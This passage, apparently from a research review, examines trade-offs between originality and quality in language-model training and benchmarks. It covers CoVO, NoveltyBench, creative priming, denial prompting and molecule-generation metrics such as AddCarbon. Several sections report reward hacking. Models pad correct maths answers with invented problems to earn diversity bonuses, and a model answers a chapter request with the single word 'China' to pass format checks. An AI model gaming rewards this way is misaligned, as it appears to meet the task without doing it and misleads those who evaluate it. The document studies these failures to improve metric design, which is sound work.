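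Another version ranked the outputs on value and on originality separately, then added the ranks. It used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the best output of a group more likely and the worst less likely. With ranks, a poem that scores enormous originality because it contains a web address can only reach the top of one list. This version met the line-level requirements half the time, compared with 60% for the untrained model, and 96% of its poems for the training requests were free of garbage. Franceschelli judged it the best balance of the four. The numbers are rough, since each version wrote only 25 poems for those requests, but ranking value and originality separately seems sound.

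The later study also tested the score without the comparison to the likeliest token. Before any training, removing this comparison raised the average originality of Llama's poems from 0.80 to 1.65 and lowered their value from −4.30 to −5.35. It barely changed how the score ranked different answers to the same request, but training could still go differently because GRPO uses the distances between scores as well as their order.

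Training without it gave much the same overall results, apart from some loss of correctness and metre on the new requests. But when Franceschelli and Musolesi read the poems, they found more grammatical errors and repetition. The measures didn't capture most of this decline because the poems still had their lines and roughly the right tone.

### Mathematics and everyday requests

Originality may conflict less with the constraint in mathematics than in a limerick, because a solution can change a good deal and still reach the right answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on about 15,000 questions. They applied CoVO to the working and, in some versions, added a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

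| Version | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.96% | 33.55% | 483 |
| CoVO | 78.12% | 33.29% | 521 |
| CoVO and KL penalty | 78.12% | 32.79% | 533 |
| CoVO and correctness reward | 78.33% | 33.76% | 503 |

The GSM8K results differ by at most five questions out of 1,319, so CoVO did not measurably reduce accuracy there. On MATH, the model trained with CoVO alone got about 12 fewer questions right out of 4,546, and the model trained with CoVO and the penalty got about 35 fewer. The researchers suggest that without a correctness reward, training probably moves the model too far from the original. If so, the penalty should have helped, but the penalised model did worse. Longer responses may partly explain the lower MATH scores, since both versions also exceeded the token limit more often.

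The gain in variety was also small. The trained models used a wider range of word sequences but scored almost the same on a measure of difference in meaning. For example, on a question about weekly savings, the original model subtracted and then divided, while the trained models set up and solved an equation, and both methods gave the answer of seven weeks.

Training without the token comparison lowered accuracy on GSM8K but raised it on MATH. The researchers suggest that the unnormalised score tends to change the model's first choice of answer, whereas the normalised score mostly keeps that choice and spreads probability over the alternatives. Changing the first choice is likely to lower accuracy when that choice is usually right, as on GSM8K, but may help when it is usually wrong.

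The largest gains came on NoveltyBench, where models give ten answers to each prompt. The researchers trained versions of Llama and Qwen that could already follow instructions on 1,000 prompts from real users, and tested them on 100 others.

| Model | Quality | Novelty (distinct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.90 | 4.31 |
| with CoVO | 3.89 | 8.71 |
| with CoVO and KL penalty | 4.88 | 7.13 |
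| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| with CoVO | 3.91 | 4.52 |
| with CoVO and KL penalty | 3.85 | 4.31 |

These figures show no trade-off between quality and the number of distinct answers when the trained models are compared with the originals. Llama doubled its number of distinct answers at the same quality, and with the penalty it improved on both measures. Qwen improved on both with or without the penalty. One alternative wording of the question used to calculate value gave Qwen higher scores on both measures.

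But the quality score is cumulative and repeated answers add nothing to it, so diversity raises the score directly. The version of Llama without the penalty gave twice as many distinct answers for the same total score, which suggests that each distinct answer was worth less on average. The penalty seems to have recovered some of that loss.

The count of distinct answers can also overstate variety. When asked to name a Spanish-speaking country, the original Llama model named three countries in its ten answers and scored 3. After CoVO training, it named four but scored 7, because the count included different phrasings of the same answer.

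One prompt is a request for the safest first digit of a password, with an instruction to give exactly one digit. The original Qwen model replied "1" every time, which followed the instruction but scored 0.45 for quality because nine of its answers were repeats. After training with CoVO and the penalty, its quality score rose to 1.13, even though several of its answers were paragraphs of password advice.

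## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

A generator that already has the best attainable mix of originality and value can increase one only by giving up some of the other. A generator that falls short of that mix, like the one that alternated between plain cake and beer cake, can improve on both. Much of the dispute over the trade-off comes from confusing these two cases, and most experiments don't show which case applies. For example, Schapiro and colleagues found in *CreativityNeuro* that unaltered models' more original answers tended to be less useful. But that pattern covers only the answers the models gave, and another answer might be both more original and more useful.

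*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting more original text from small language models. The models finished stories, wrote single lines of poetry and solved practical problems with everyday objects. The paper measured originality as the share of short word sequences in the output that did not occur in the model's training data. GPT-4o rated quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1.

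Raising the sampling temperature of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model from 0.5 to 2 steadily increased its originality, but past some point quality fell by enough to outweigh the gain. Anyone who saw only these results might conclude that OLMo couldn't have more of both. Yet a version of OLMo with further training to follow instructions did better on both measures in all three tasks (originality here is for five-token sequences):

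| Task | Quality, base model | Quality, instruction-tuned | Originality, base model | Originality, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Poetry lines | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Practical problems | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and that gain may be so large because the poetry requests closely resemble the format of the instruction training. Still, the temperature results came from one way of using one model, and a model of that size can exceed the limit they suggested.

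### Do better models become less original?

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, found signs of a conflict as models grow. Their benchmark has 1,859 Python programming problems. Of these, 1,308 require the model to combine code from different areas, such as data processing and graph algorithms. The other 551 test exploration by requiring the model to solve a task without using the obvious method.

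A program's quality depends on whether it passes its tests. Its novelty is its distance from a baseline program. For exploration problems, the baseline is a solution to the same task without the ban. For combination problems, the researchers average the distances from the programs that went into the problem. The distance between programs $u$ and $v$ is

$$N(u,v) = \bigl(1 - \cos(e_u, e_v)\bigr) + \left(1 - \frac{|G_u \cap G_v|}{|G_u \cup G_v|}\right)$$

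where $e$ is a program's embedding and $G$ is the set of four-character sequences in it. The first part measures difference in what the code does, and the second measures difference in how it is written.

Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models passed more tests, but their novelty fell or levelled off. The researchers call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models settle more firmly on standard solutions. They also describe novelty and correctness as largely unrelated, which fits the cases where novelty levelled off better than those where it fell.

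The novelty average also apparently includes programs that failed. Suppose working programs have an average novelty of 0.5 and failed ones 0.9. A model that gets 10% of problems right then averages 0.86, and one that gets 50% right averages 0.70, although their working programs are equally novel. Some of the decline in novelty with model size could therefore reflect fewer failed programs.

The published figures allow a rough check for some models. The benchmark's creativity score is the average of quality times novelty. If quality is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, dividing this score by the pass rate gives the average novelty of the programs that passed:

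$$\frac{E[Q \times N]}{E[Q]} = E[N \mid Q = 1]$$

The table applies this to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with a plain prompt and with one improved by AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system.

| Problems and prompt | Pass rate | Novelty, all programs | Novelty, passing programs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, plain | 36.4% | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| Combination, evolved | 39.0% | 1.66 | 1.55 |
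| Exploration, plain | 23.5% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Exploration, evolved | 26.6% | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On combination problems, correctness and novelty both rose, whether novelty was measured across all programs or only those that worked, so it was possible to improve on the plain prompt in both respects. On exploration problems, novelty rose across all programs but fell slightly among those that worked. With the evolved prompt, the model also solved some extra problems, and those solutions may be closer to the baseline, so the fall may not mean that any solution became less novel. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same search raised correctness and slightly lowered novelty on both kinds of problem.

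*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested how training affects the poems a model writes. It compared the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1, which had learned only to predict text, with two aligned versions of the same size, which had further training to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers picked five poems per model at random and held separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Online raters compared the poems in pairs, 60 times per contest and 720 times in all.

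| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", and one of Tulu's with "Rich aroma fills the air". It's easy to see why the first seemed more original and the second more pleasant.

Raters' preferences were almost unrelated to originality (rank correlation −0.08) and more closely related to pleasantness (0.34). The base model's typical poem did badly on preference, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, but one of its poems won a contest. There were only four contests of each type, so a few different poems could have changed the tally. The contests also don't measure adherence, because West and Potts kept sampling until they had enough four-line poems and discarded the rest.

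These results seem to contradict the OLMo results, where alignment made text more original, but the two studies measured different things. A line about morning coffee may contain word sequences that never occurred in the training data and still strike a reader as familiar. The result also depends on which text the output is compared with. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that the Creativity Index goes down after alignment training, while their own measure goes up. The Creativity Index looks for matching text in a large web collection, whereas their measure uses the model's training data.

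### Novelty among correct answers

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) discarded wrong answers before measuring novelty, so that broken answers could not count as novel. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of very small models whose training data is public. For each answer, a search program retrieved the 100 most similar passages from the training data, and a more precise model compared those passages with pieces of the answer 50 to 500 tokens long. The researchers divided the resulting similarity by the typical similarity of reference texts, which people wrote in most of the tests. A score of 1 means that an answer is about as close to the training data as the reference texts are, and a lower score means that it is more novel.

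The instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models gave more novel correct answers than the base models on school mathematics, questions that invite common misconceptions, and text rewriting. The larger instruction-tuned model also got more mathematics problems right, 649 against 394 for its base version, so both correctness and novelty improved. The novelty measure should be less sensitive to rewording than a count of new word sequences.

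But the two models answered different sets of questions correctly, and the extra questions that the tuned model got right may tend to produce more novel answers. The correctness check also let through at least one doubtful case. When the models were asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model's answer, that it isn't harmful, scored 4.88 for similarity, while the tuned model's answer, that gum can block the digestive system, scored 0.51. The check accepted both as correct, although the reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system.

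Size had the opposite effect to instruction tuning. Correct answers from the SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters were more novel than those from the models with 1.7 billion, which agrees with the trend in CreativeBench. But the smaller base model got only 40 mathematics problems right, probably the easier ones, so this comparison has the same weakness.

### How creative priming works

The studies above mostly compare existing models. Albalak and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off between originality and quality with a method called creative priming. A priming model reads the request and writes a short piece of advice, called a primer. A response model then answers the request with the primer in its context. In one example, the request was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. The primer suggested a single object that shouldn't exist in that era,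 and the response described an obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal embedded in its cracks.

Training changes only the priming model. For each request, this model writes eight primers, and the response model writes eight responses to each. A primer gets a high reward if its responses are good, are very different from the untrained model's usual answers, and differ from one another and from the responses to other primers. The reward is also higher for primers that are specific to the request and unlike other primers. GRPO then makes primers with higher rewards more likely.

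The researchers separate the two models because of what they call the creative paradox. Training that rewards an original response makes similar responses more likely, so the response soon stops being original. Rewarding the advice instead should reinforce a way of finding new responses.

They tested the method on the 100 prompts of NoveltyBench, with 64 responses to each. To count, a response had to pass two marks:

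- Its distance in meaning from the nearest of 64 ordinary answers, which the same response model wrote without a primer, had to exceed 0.2. Earlier work had found that answers to the same prompt usually lie closer together than that.
- Its quality, according to a judge model, had to exceed the average quality of those ordinary answers.

A classifier then grouped the surviving responses by meaning and counted the groups, so ten good, original responses with the same idea would count as one.

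Two of the compared methods train the response model directly. DARLING rewards quality and differences in meaning within a group of answers. Diversified GRPO (DGRPO) rewards quality and distance between the answers' embeddings. For the results below, the researchers added a reward to both methods for distance from the untrained model's answers. The table shows distances multiplied by 100.

| Response model and method | Distance from ordinary answers | Average quality | Novel, good and distinct responses |
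|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | – | 90.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, DGRPO | 25.6 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DARLING | 24.7 | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, priming | 25.0 | 85.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no primer | – | 89.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4, verbalized sampling | 25.5 | 85.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4, priming | 24.5 | 94.3 | 21.9 |

The three trained versions of Qwen are almost equally far from the ordinary answers, but their quality ranges from 77.3 to 88.4. If a given level of originality always lowered quality by the same amount, the three should have scored about the same.

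DARLING kept more quality than priming at nearly the same distance. Without the reward for distance, DARLING raised quality to 93.6 and gave slightly more distinct answers than the untrained model. Priming's higher count comes mostly from variety. Before any filtering, its 64 responses formed 45 groups on average, compared with 28 for DARLING.

All three methods still lost some quality compared with the untrained Qwen. Training DGRPO with groups of 64 responses instead of 8 raised the distance to 33.5 but lowered quality to 69.1. Even with groups of 8, its responses averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the untrained model, so training for originality had changed the form of the answers as well as their ideas.

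With GPT-5.4, priming raised quality and originality together, although the priming model had been trained only with Qwen. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and quality also rose very slightly with GPT-5-nano. Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several unlikely answers with their estimated probabilities, moved GPT-5.4 about as far from its ordinary answers as priming did, but quality was nine points lower than with priming. GPT-5.4 could therefore move that far from its ordinary answers without the quality loss seen with verbalized sampling.

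The judge's quality score includes surprise, along with instruction-following, coherence, completeness, conciseness, clarity and one to three qualities specific to the prompt. A surprising answer can therefore score well on both originality and quality, which may explain part of the joint gain. An answer can also pass the quality threshold while missing something the user asked for, because instruction-following is only one of at least seven items.

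### Can a requirement make a generator more original?

A requirement that rules out a generator's usual outputs can push the generator towards unusual ones. Suppose a model solves a programming problem with a loop 90% of the time, recursion (a function that calls itself) 8% of the time, and a rarer technique 2% of the time. If we ban loops and the model complies, with the relative probabilities of the other two techniques unchanged, it will use recursion 80% of the time and the rarer technique 20% of the time. The average surprisal of its choice, measured by the original probabilities, rises from 0.38 to 2.80 nats.

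Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, turned this idea into a method called denial prompting. (They are not the group behind the Creativity Index.) It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 solves a programming problem.
2. GPT-4 lists the techniques in its solution, such as loops or recursion.
3. A program picks one of these techniques at random and adds a ban on it to the problem.
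4. GPT-4 solves the problem again, and the process repeats up to five times, with every earlier ban still in force.

The researchers applied this to 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming competition site. Without bans, GPT-4 mostly used common techniques, much as people do. As the bans accumulated, it used less common and more sophisticated ones. Only 97 of the problems reached five bans, partly because there were sometimes no new techniques left to ban.

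Using an unusual technique doesn't help if the program fails, so Lu and colleagues designed a score called NeoGauge that checks both. Its first part, convergent creativity, is the share of solutions that pass every test and avoid every banned technique. For $t$ bans and $n$ solutions, this is

$$\text{convergent}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{solution } i \text{ is correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{solution } i \text{ uses no banned technique}]$$

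where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The second part, divergent creativity, looks for techniques that don't appear in 30 correct human solutions to the same problem. NeoGauge is the probability that a solution succeeds on both parts.

In one example, GPT-4's first solution was correct but used only techniques that people had already used. After the use of some techniques was banned, it produced a solution that used new techniques but was wrong and broke the ban. Neither solution counts as creative under NeoGauge. GPT-4 scored highest of the models in the study, but all of them are now old.

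In one exploration problem from CreativeBench, banning the usual method did produce a working alternative. The task is to find the largest number of hamburgers someone can make from the ingredients in stock and a budget for buying more. The usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. With binary search banned, the model first calculated how many hamburgers it could make from the stock alone, then used that figure to set up a different search.

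The evidence is less favourable for ordinary text. Padmakumar and colleagues tried methods such as denial prompting on stories, poetry lines and practical problems. The outputs became slightly more original but slightly worse, though the results varied somewhat between tasks.

Whether a ban counts as increasing originality also depends on the reference model used to calculate surprisal. In the example with loops, the surprisal is 2.80 nats when the reference model is not conditioned on the ban. When it is, recursion becomes the expected choice and the average surprisal is only 0.50 nats. Franceschelli and Musolesi's reward takes the request into account, so it would reward this kind of change only slightly.

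Varshney and Varshney's remark that people are often more creative with more constraints is harder to test. NeoGauge can't be used to test it because the people who wrote its human solutions were free to use any technique. A model under a ban therefore gets credit for methods that people had no reason to try. A controlled test would randomly assign programmers to solve the problems with or without the bans, then compare their solutions. It would also need to account for time, because programmers who can't use the obvious method may think for longer.

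Requirements that don't rule out the obvious idea may not increase originality. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares ten prompts asking for uses of everyday objects. The prompt that forbade titles and colons produced the least varied and least unusual answers. That ban leaves every obvious use available, so there was little reason to expect it to improve the ideas. It is less clear why the answers became more alike, but removing titles may have removed some of the wording that set them apart.

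*Generative Ontology* (2026) also found that adding structural constraints removed structural errors from generated game designs without affecting their creative quality. The largest creative gains came from combining the constraints with a more specialised system design.

Adding one requirement can also make another easier to meet, which is separate from any effect on originality. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), models met a target for drug-likeness more often when the request also asked for related properties, such as absorption in the gut. Molecules with one of these properties often have the others too, so the extra requirements steered the models towards molecules that also met the original target. The number of requirements alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

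### Rhyme without repetition

A strict form might make poems more alike, since every limerick needs the same pattern of rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked at repetition in about 1.1 million poems that 16 open-weight models wrote in response to requests covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics.

The models repeated themselves a great deal. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, two models from different families began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Many other openings would also have met the five-syllable requirement for a haiku's first line.

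The models were also capable of more varied rhyme than they usually produced. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes. The figure was about 12% in a collection of published human poems, although the collection's size (only 1,442 poems) and mix of forms make the comparison rough.

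Repetition also varied between forms. Matthews and Hamilton measured the share of distinct content words that two poems on the same topic had in common. Haiku had the highest average, at 0.159, and couplets the lowest, at 0.082. Couplets normally rhyme, unlike haiku, so a rhyming form does not necessarily lead to more repetition.

These results make it unlikely that rhyme itself forces models to keep using the same few words. But Matthews and Hamilton did not measure adherence to form or metre, so the results don't show whether the more varied poems followed their forms well. Some of the rarer rhymes may come from poems with the wrong number of lines.

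## How can one component be exploited to raise the whole score?

A combined score can reward a bad output when a large gain on one component outweighs failure on another (compensation). It can also do so when a component gives credit for something its designers didn't mean to reward (a measurement gap).

The seven unrhymed lines about the cat reasonably scored 10 for originality and 5 for value. Because the two marks were added, the high originality mark compensated for the lower value mark and put the lines ahead of a good limerick with 2 and 7. Anyone who prefers the limerick can change the rule, for example by requiring at least 6 for value. The Llama model that wrote only "a poem" exploited a gap in the measurement, since those words made the request easy to guess without meeting it.

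A new rule for combining the components can cure compensation, but it can't repair a component that measures the wrong thing. Take three answers to a sum, with invented marks from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Correctness | Diversity | Sum, diversity counted double | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct, then a page of irrelevant text | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
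| Wrong and very unusual | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer above the short correct one. Multiplying the scores corrects that order, but the padded answer ranks first under both rules. Adding a pass mark for correctness wouldn't change this, because the padded answer passes. It scores at least as well as the short one under any rule where a higher mark never lowers the total. Diversity could be left out of the total, but then there would be no point in measuring it.

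### Correct answers with irrelevant text added

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) encountered this kind of padding in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their training method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), has a model write a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer earns a reward for quality plus a bonus for what it adds to the group's diversity.

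To measure diversity, DQO scales each answer's embedding to a vector of length 1. A matrix $L$ holds the cosine of the angle between every pair of vectors, and the diversity of the group is the determinant of $L$. This is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two answers whose vectors have cosine $c$, it equals $1 - c^2$, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

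The researchers chose the determinant partly because a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers, can score duplicated answers above distinct ones. Suppose four answers form two pairs of duplicates, and the two pairs point in opposite directions. If distance is one minus the cosine, two of the six possible pairings are at distance 0 and four are at distance 2, for an average of 1.33. Four mutually perpendicular answers average only 1, although they contain four ideas instead of two. The determinant is 0 for the duplicates and 1 for the perpendicular answers.

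Something similar happened when a model was trained to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 times. Trained for quality alone, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. With average distance as the diversity measure, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. With the determinant, it recommended eleven cities, though it chose Budapest 45 times.

In practice the bonus for answer $i$ is

$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

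where $L_{-i}$ leaves that answer out, $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the logarithm from becoming hugely negative, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. With groups of four and $\alpha = 1$, the settings for most of the experiments, the bonus runs from 0.22 when all the answers point the same way to 0.69 when they are all perpendicular. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, giving a wrong answer for the sake of diversity can't pay, because it loses 1 and gains at most 0.47. Adding something to a correct answer can.

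On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model learned to add unrelated material after a correct answer. The quality reward in these runs depended only on the final answer. One problem said that Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver ones, and asked for the total. The model correctly answered 110, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and started to solve it.

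The final-answer check gave this response the same mark as one that stopped at 110. The embedding covered the whole text, so the powers of five moved the response away from the others in its group. When all four answers are correct, GRPO cancels out the correctness reward, so only the diversity bonus separates them.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop the padding by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that an off-topic response would score little for being different. The model then produced padding that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved another problem about how many minutes Bobby walks his dog.

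Invented marks show why the dog gets through:

| Text after the correct answer | Diversity | Similarity to prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| A problem about powers of five | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| A problem about Bobby's dog | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Multiplication works here, since padding with the powers of five now scores lower than no padding. But the new component, which was meant to measure relevance, measures shared subject matter instead, and the dog problem has a lot of it.

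The exploit disappeared when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model scores the whole response, so adding an irrelevant second problem can lower the quality reward as well as raise the diversity bonus. On GSM8K, DQO with the reward model was correct on 76.3% of single attempts, against 76.8% for training on quality alone. Its chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts was higher, at 91.2% against 87.9%, and its responses had more varied wording.

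This fix depends on the reward model penalising padding, which not every reward model does. Chen and colleagues give one example of each exploit and don't say how often either occurred, so it is hard to know how completely the fix worked.

Diversity can also start to compensate for low quality again after the gap has closed. The researchers tried shrinking the identity matrix in the formula to a tenth of its size, which makes the logarithm far more sensitive to similar answers. For groups of four with $\alpha = 1$, the difference between the smallest and largest possible diversity bonus rises from 0.47 to about 2.1. They had scaled the quality reward to a maximum of roughly 1, so the diversity bonus could now outweigh the entire quality reward.

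On Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44 while the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96. Halving $\alpha$ brought quality back to 6.04. Changing how the components were combined was enough here, as we'd expect when the reward model detects the damage but the total gives it too little weight. The quality figures come from the same reward model that guided the training, so they would miss any padding that it scored highly.

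### Short outputs that pass every check

In the DQO experiments, the model earned more reward for writing longer text. When a reward checks only surface requirements, however, adding text can reduce the reward, and the model learns to write almost nothing.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, an existing set of prompts with requirements that a program can check. The reward is 1 if the response meets every listed requirement and 1/256 if it misses any. The reward does not depend on whether the response does the task.

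One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–1912, with no word repeated more than four times. The trained model's complete response was "China", which earned full marks. Another prompt asked for three levels of nested quotation marks and the number of solutions to an equation. The model wrote increasing numbers inside quotation marks, up to 427, without solving the equation. That response was long, so the model could exploit the reward without being brief.

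It was a common one, though. The researchers tested the model on 200 responses to held-out prompts every ten training steps. The median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. The share of responses that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words reached 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390. (The two figures of 28.5 at step 180 measure different things.)

Some short responses also seem to have failed. The median response at step 180 was 28.5 words long, so at least half were under 30 words, yet only 28.5% of all responses were both that short and high-scoring. Goldstein and colleagues report that the reward had reached 1.0 by then, but not every held-out response can have scored 1.0.

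A short response is more likely to meet every requirement. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking some requirement, independently of the others. A single sentence then passes with probability 0.98, while a chapter of thirty sentences passes with probability $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.55. If the reward depends only on passing, training will favour the single sentence.

Under IFTrain's rule, a response that misses any one of the checked requirements loses nearly all its reward, so meeting the others can't make up for it. The failure occurred because no component of the reward measured whether a request for a chapter produced a chapter.

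For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on their own set, LIFT-Train. Each task is to write a document on a topic, usually with an outline and requirements for particular sections. A program checks requirements such as the language or the number of times a word appears, and a judge model checks whether a section covers the required content. In tasks with an outline, following it counts for 10% of the score. In this run, the median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

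LIFT-Train's score adds up partial credit, so a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. Goldstein and colleagues say that a response that met every formatting requirement but contained no meaningful document would score close to zero. Their formula seems to allow a higher score, because requirements about language, letter case and keywords share 90% of the score with the judged requirements. If the two kinds are equally common, a response that follows the outline and meets every requirement except the judged ones scores about 0.55.

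The judge is also lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators had marked as failing a requirement. Despite the judge's weaknesses, the model kept writing documents of a sensible length, probably because writing the requested content was still the surest way to get a high score. An imperfect measure of the task seems to have protected against exploitation better than a strict rule that didn't measure the task.

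The comparison isn't clean, since a prompt for a document calls for a longer response than many of IFTrain's prompts do. But length also didn't collapse when training used a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, where the prompts look more like IFTrain's and the reward still includes content. The topics still differed, but this result makes the missing content component the most likely explanation for the collapse on IFTrain.

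### One extra carbon atom

Molecule generation has an even simpler example, in which nobody trained a model. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for programs that generate drug-like molecules, gives each generator five separate scores. One is novelty, the share of the generator's valid, distinct molecules that are absent from the training set. Two others measure how closely the generated molecules, as a group, resemble the training set, one by comparing physical and chemical properties and the other by comparing representations in a neural network called ChemNet.

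In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested a program called AddCarbon. It works as follows:

1. Pick a molecule from the training set.
2. Insert one carbon atom at a random place in its SMILES string, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text.
3. Return the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't in the training set.

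Ethanol, for example, is CCO in this notation, and one more C turns it into CCCO, which is propanol. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, gives these scores, where 1 is best:

| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | Property match | ChemNet match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying training molecules | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
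| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| VAE (a neural network) | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Graph MCTS (a search method) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

Copying the training set scores zero for novelty. The search method finds new molecules, but they don't look much like the training set. AddCarbon gets the top novelty score and still matches the training set closely, because it barely changes the training molecules. Novelty is scored yes or no for each molecule, so changing one atom scores as high as creating an entirely new structure. Renz and colleagues call the measure "rather permissive".

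Reporting the scores separately doesn't reveal the exploit. AddCarbon does at least as well as the VAE on all five scores and better on three, so any sensible way of combining the scores would rank AddCarbon higher.

Renz and colleagues proposed a different test, which measures the probability a generator assigns to real molecules that weren't in its training data. AddCarbon should do badly on it, because it can't produce anything more than one carbon away from a training molecule. But the test works only for generators that assign probabilities.

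Later benchmarks have mostly kept the exact-match measure but no longer rely on it. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, still counts a molecule as novel if it is absent from the supplied collection, but warns that novelty and uniqueness don't show that a generator goes beyond familiar chemistry or that its molecules have useful biological activity. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites AddCarbon as a reason to treat both measures as checks against copying and duplication. *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) includes them in a minimum first set of checks, before tests of properties, structure and predicted binding to a target protein.

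Exact-match novelty has also become less informative because many generators score well on it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026) reports several models with validity and novelty at or near 100% on one common dataset.

Another response is to compare new generators with simple editing programs. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023) found in *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* that making random changes to known molecules over many rounds outperformed many complicated machine learning methods. They want reviewers to require new methods to have a clear advantage over this approach. The requirement doesn't fix the novelty score, but it makes a high score harder to present as an achievement when a simple program can match it.

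Some researchers have replaced the novelty measure. *Prospective de novo drug design with deep interactome learning* breaks each molecule into structural features and calculates how many it shares with the most similar training molecule. Adding one carbon to a large molecule leaves most of these features unchanged, so it raises the novelty score only slightly.

*MolHIT* (2026) counts new scaffolds. A scaffold is a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Adding a carbon to a side chain therefore no longer counts, but adding one to a chain between two rings still does, because it changes the scaffold. The count can still be exploited, but in fewer ways. MolHIT also counts how many scaffolds from a held-out set of real molecules the generator recovers, to check that it isn't just producing odd structures.

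Measuring novelty as a graded distance prevents AddCarbon's exploit, but a useless output can still have a large distance. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (Negishi, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how far generated crystals lay from the nearest training crystal. CDVAE, an early generator, had the highest average distance. Of its five most novel crystals, one failed a basic test of chemical validity and three more were predicted to be unstable. The distances were accurate, since these crystals were unlike anything in the training data.

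A combination rule can address the remaining problem. Negishi and colleagues multiply novelty by stability and uniqueness, so a crystal with a stability score of zero scores zero overall, however novel it is. Multiplication would not penalise a one-atom edit that left the crystal stable if the novelty measure wrongly counted the result as new.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

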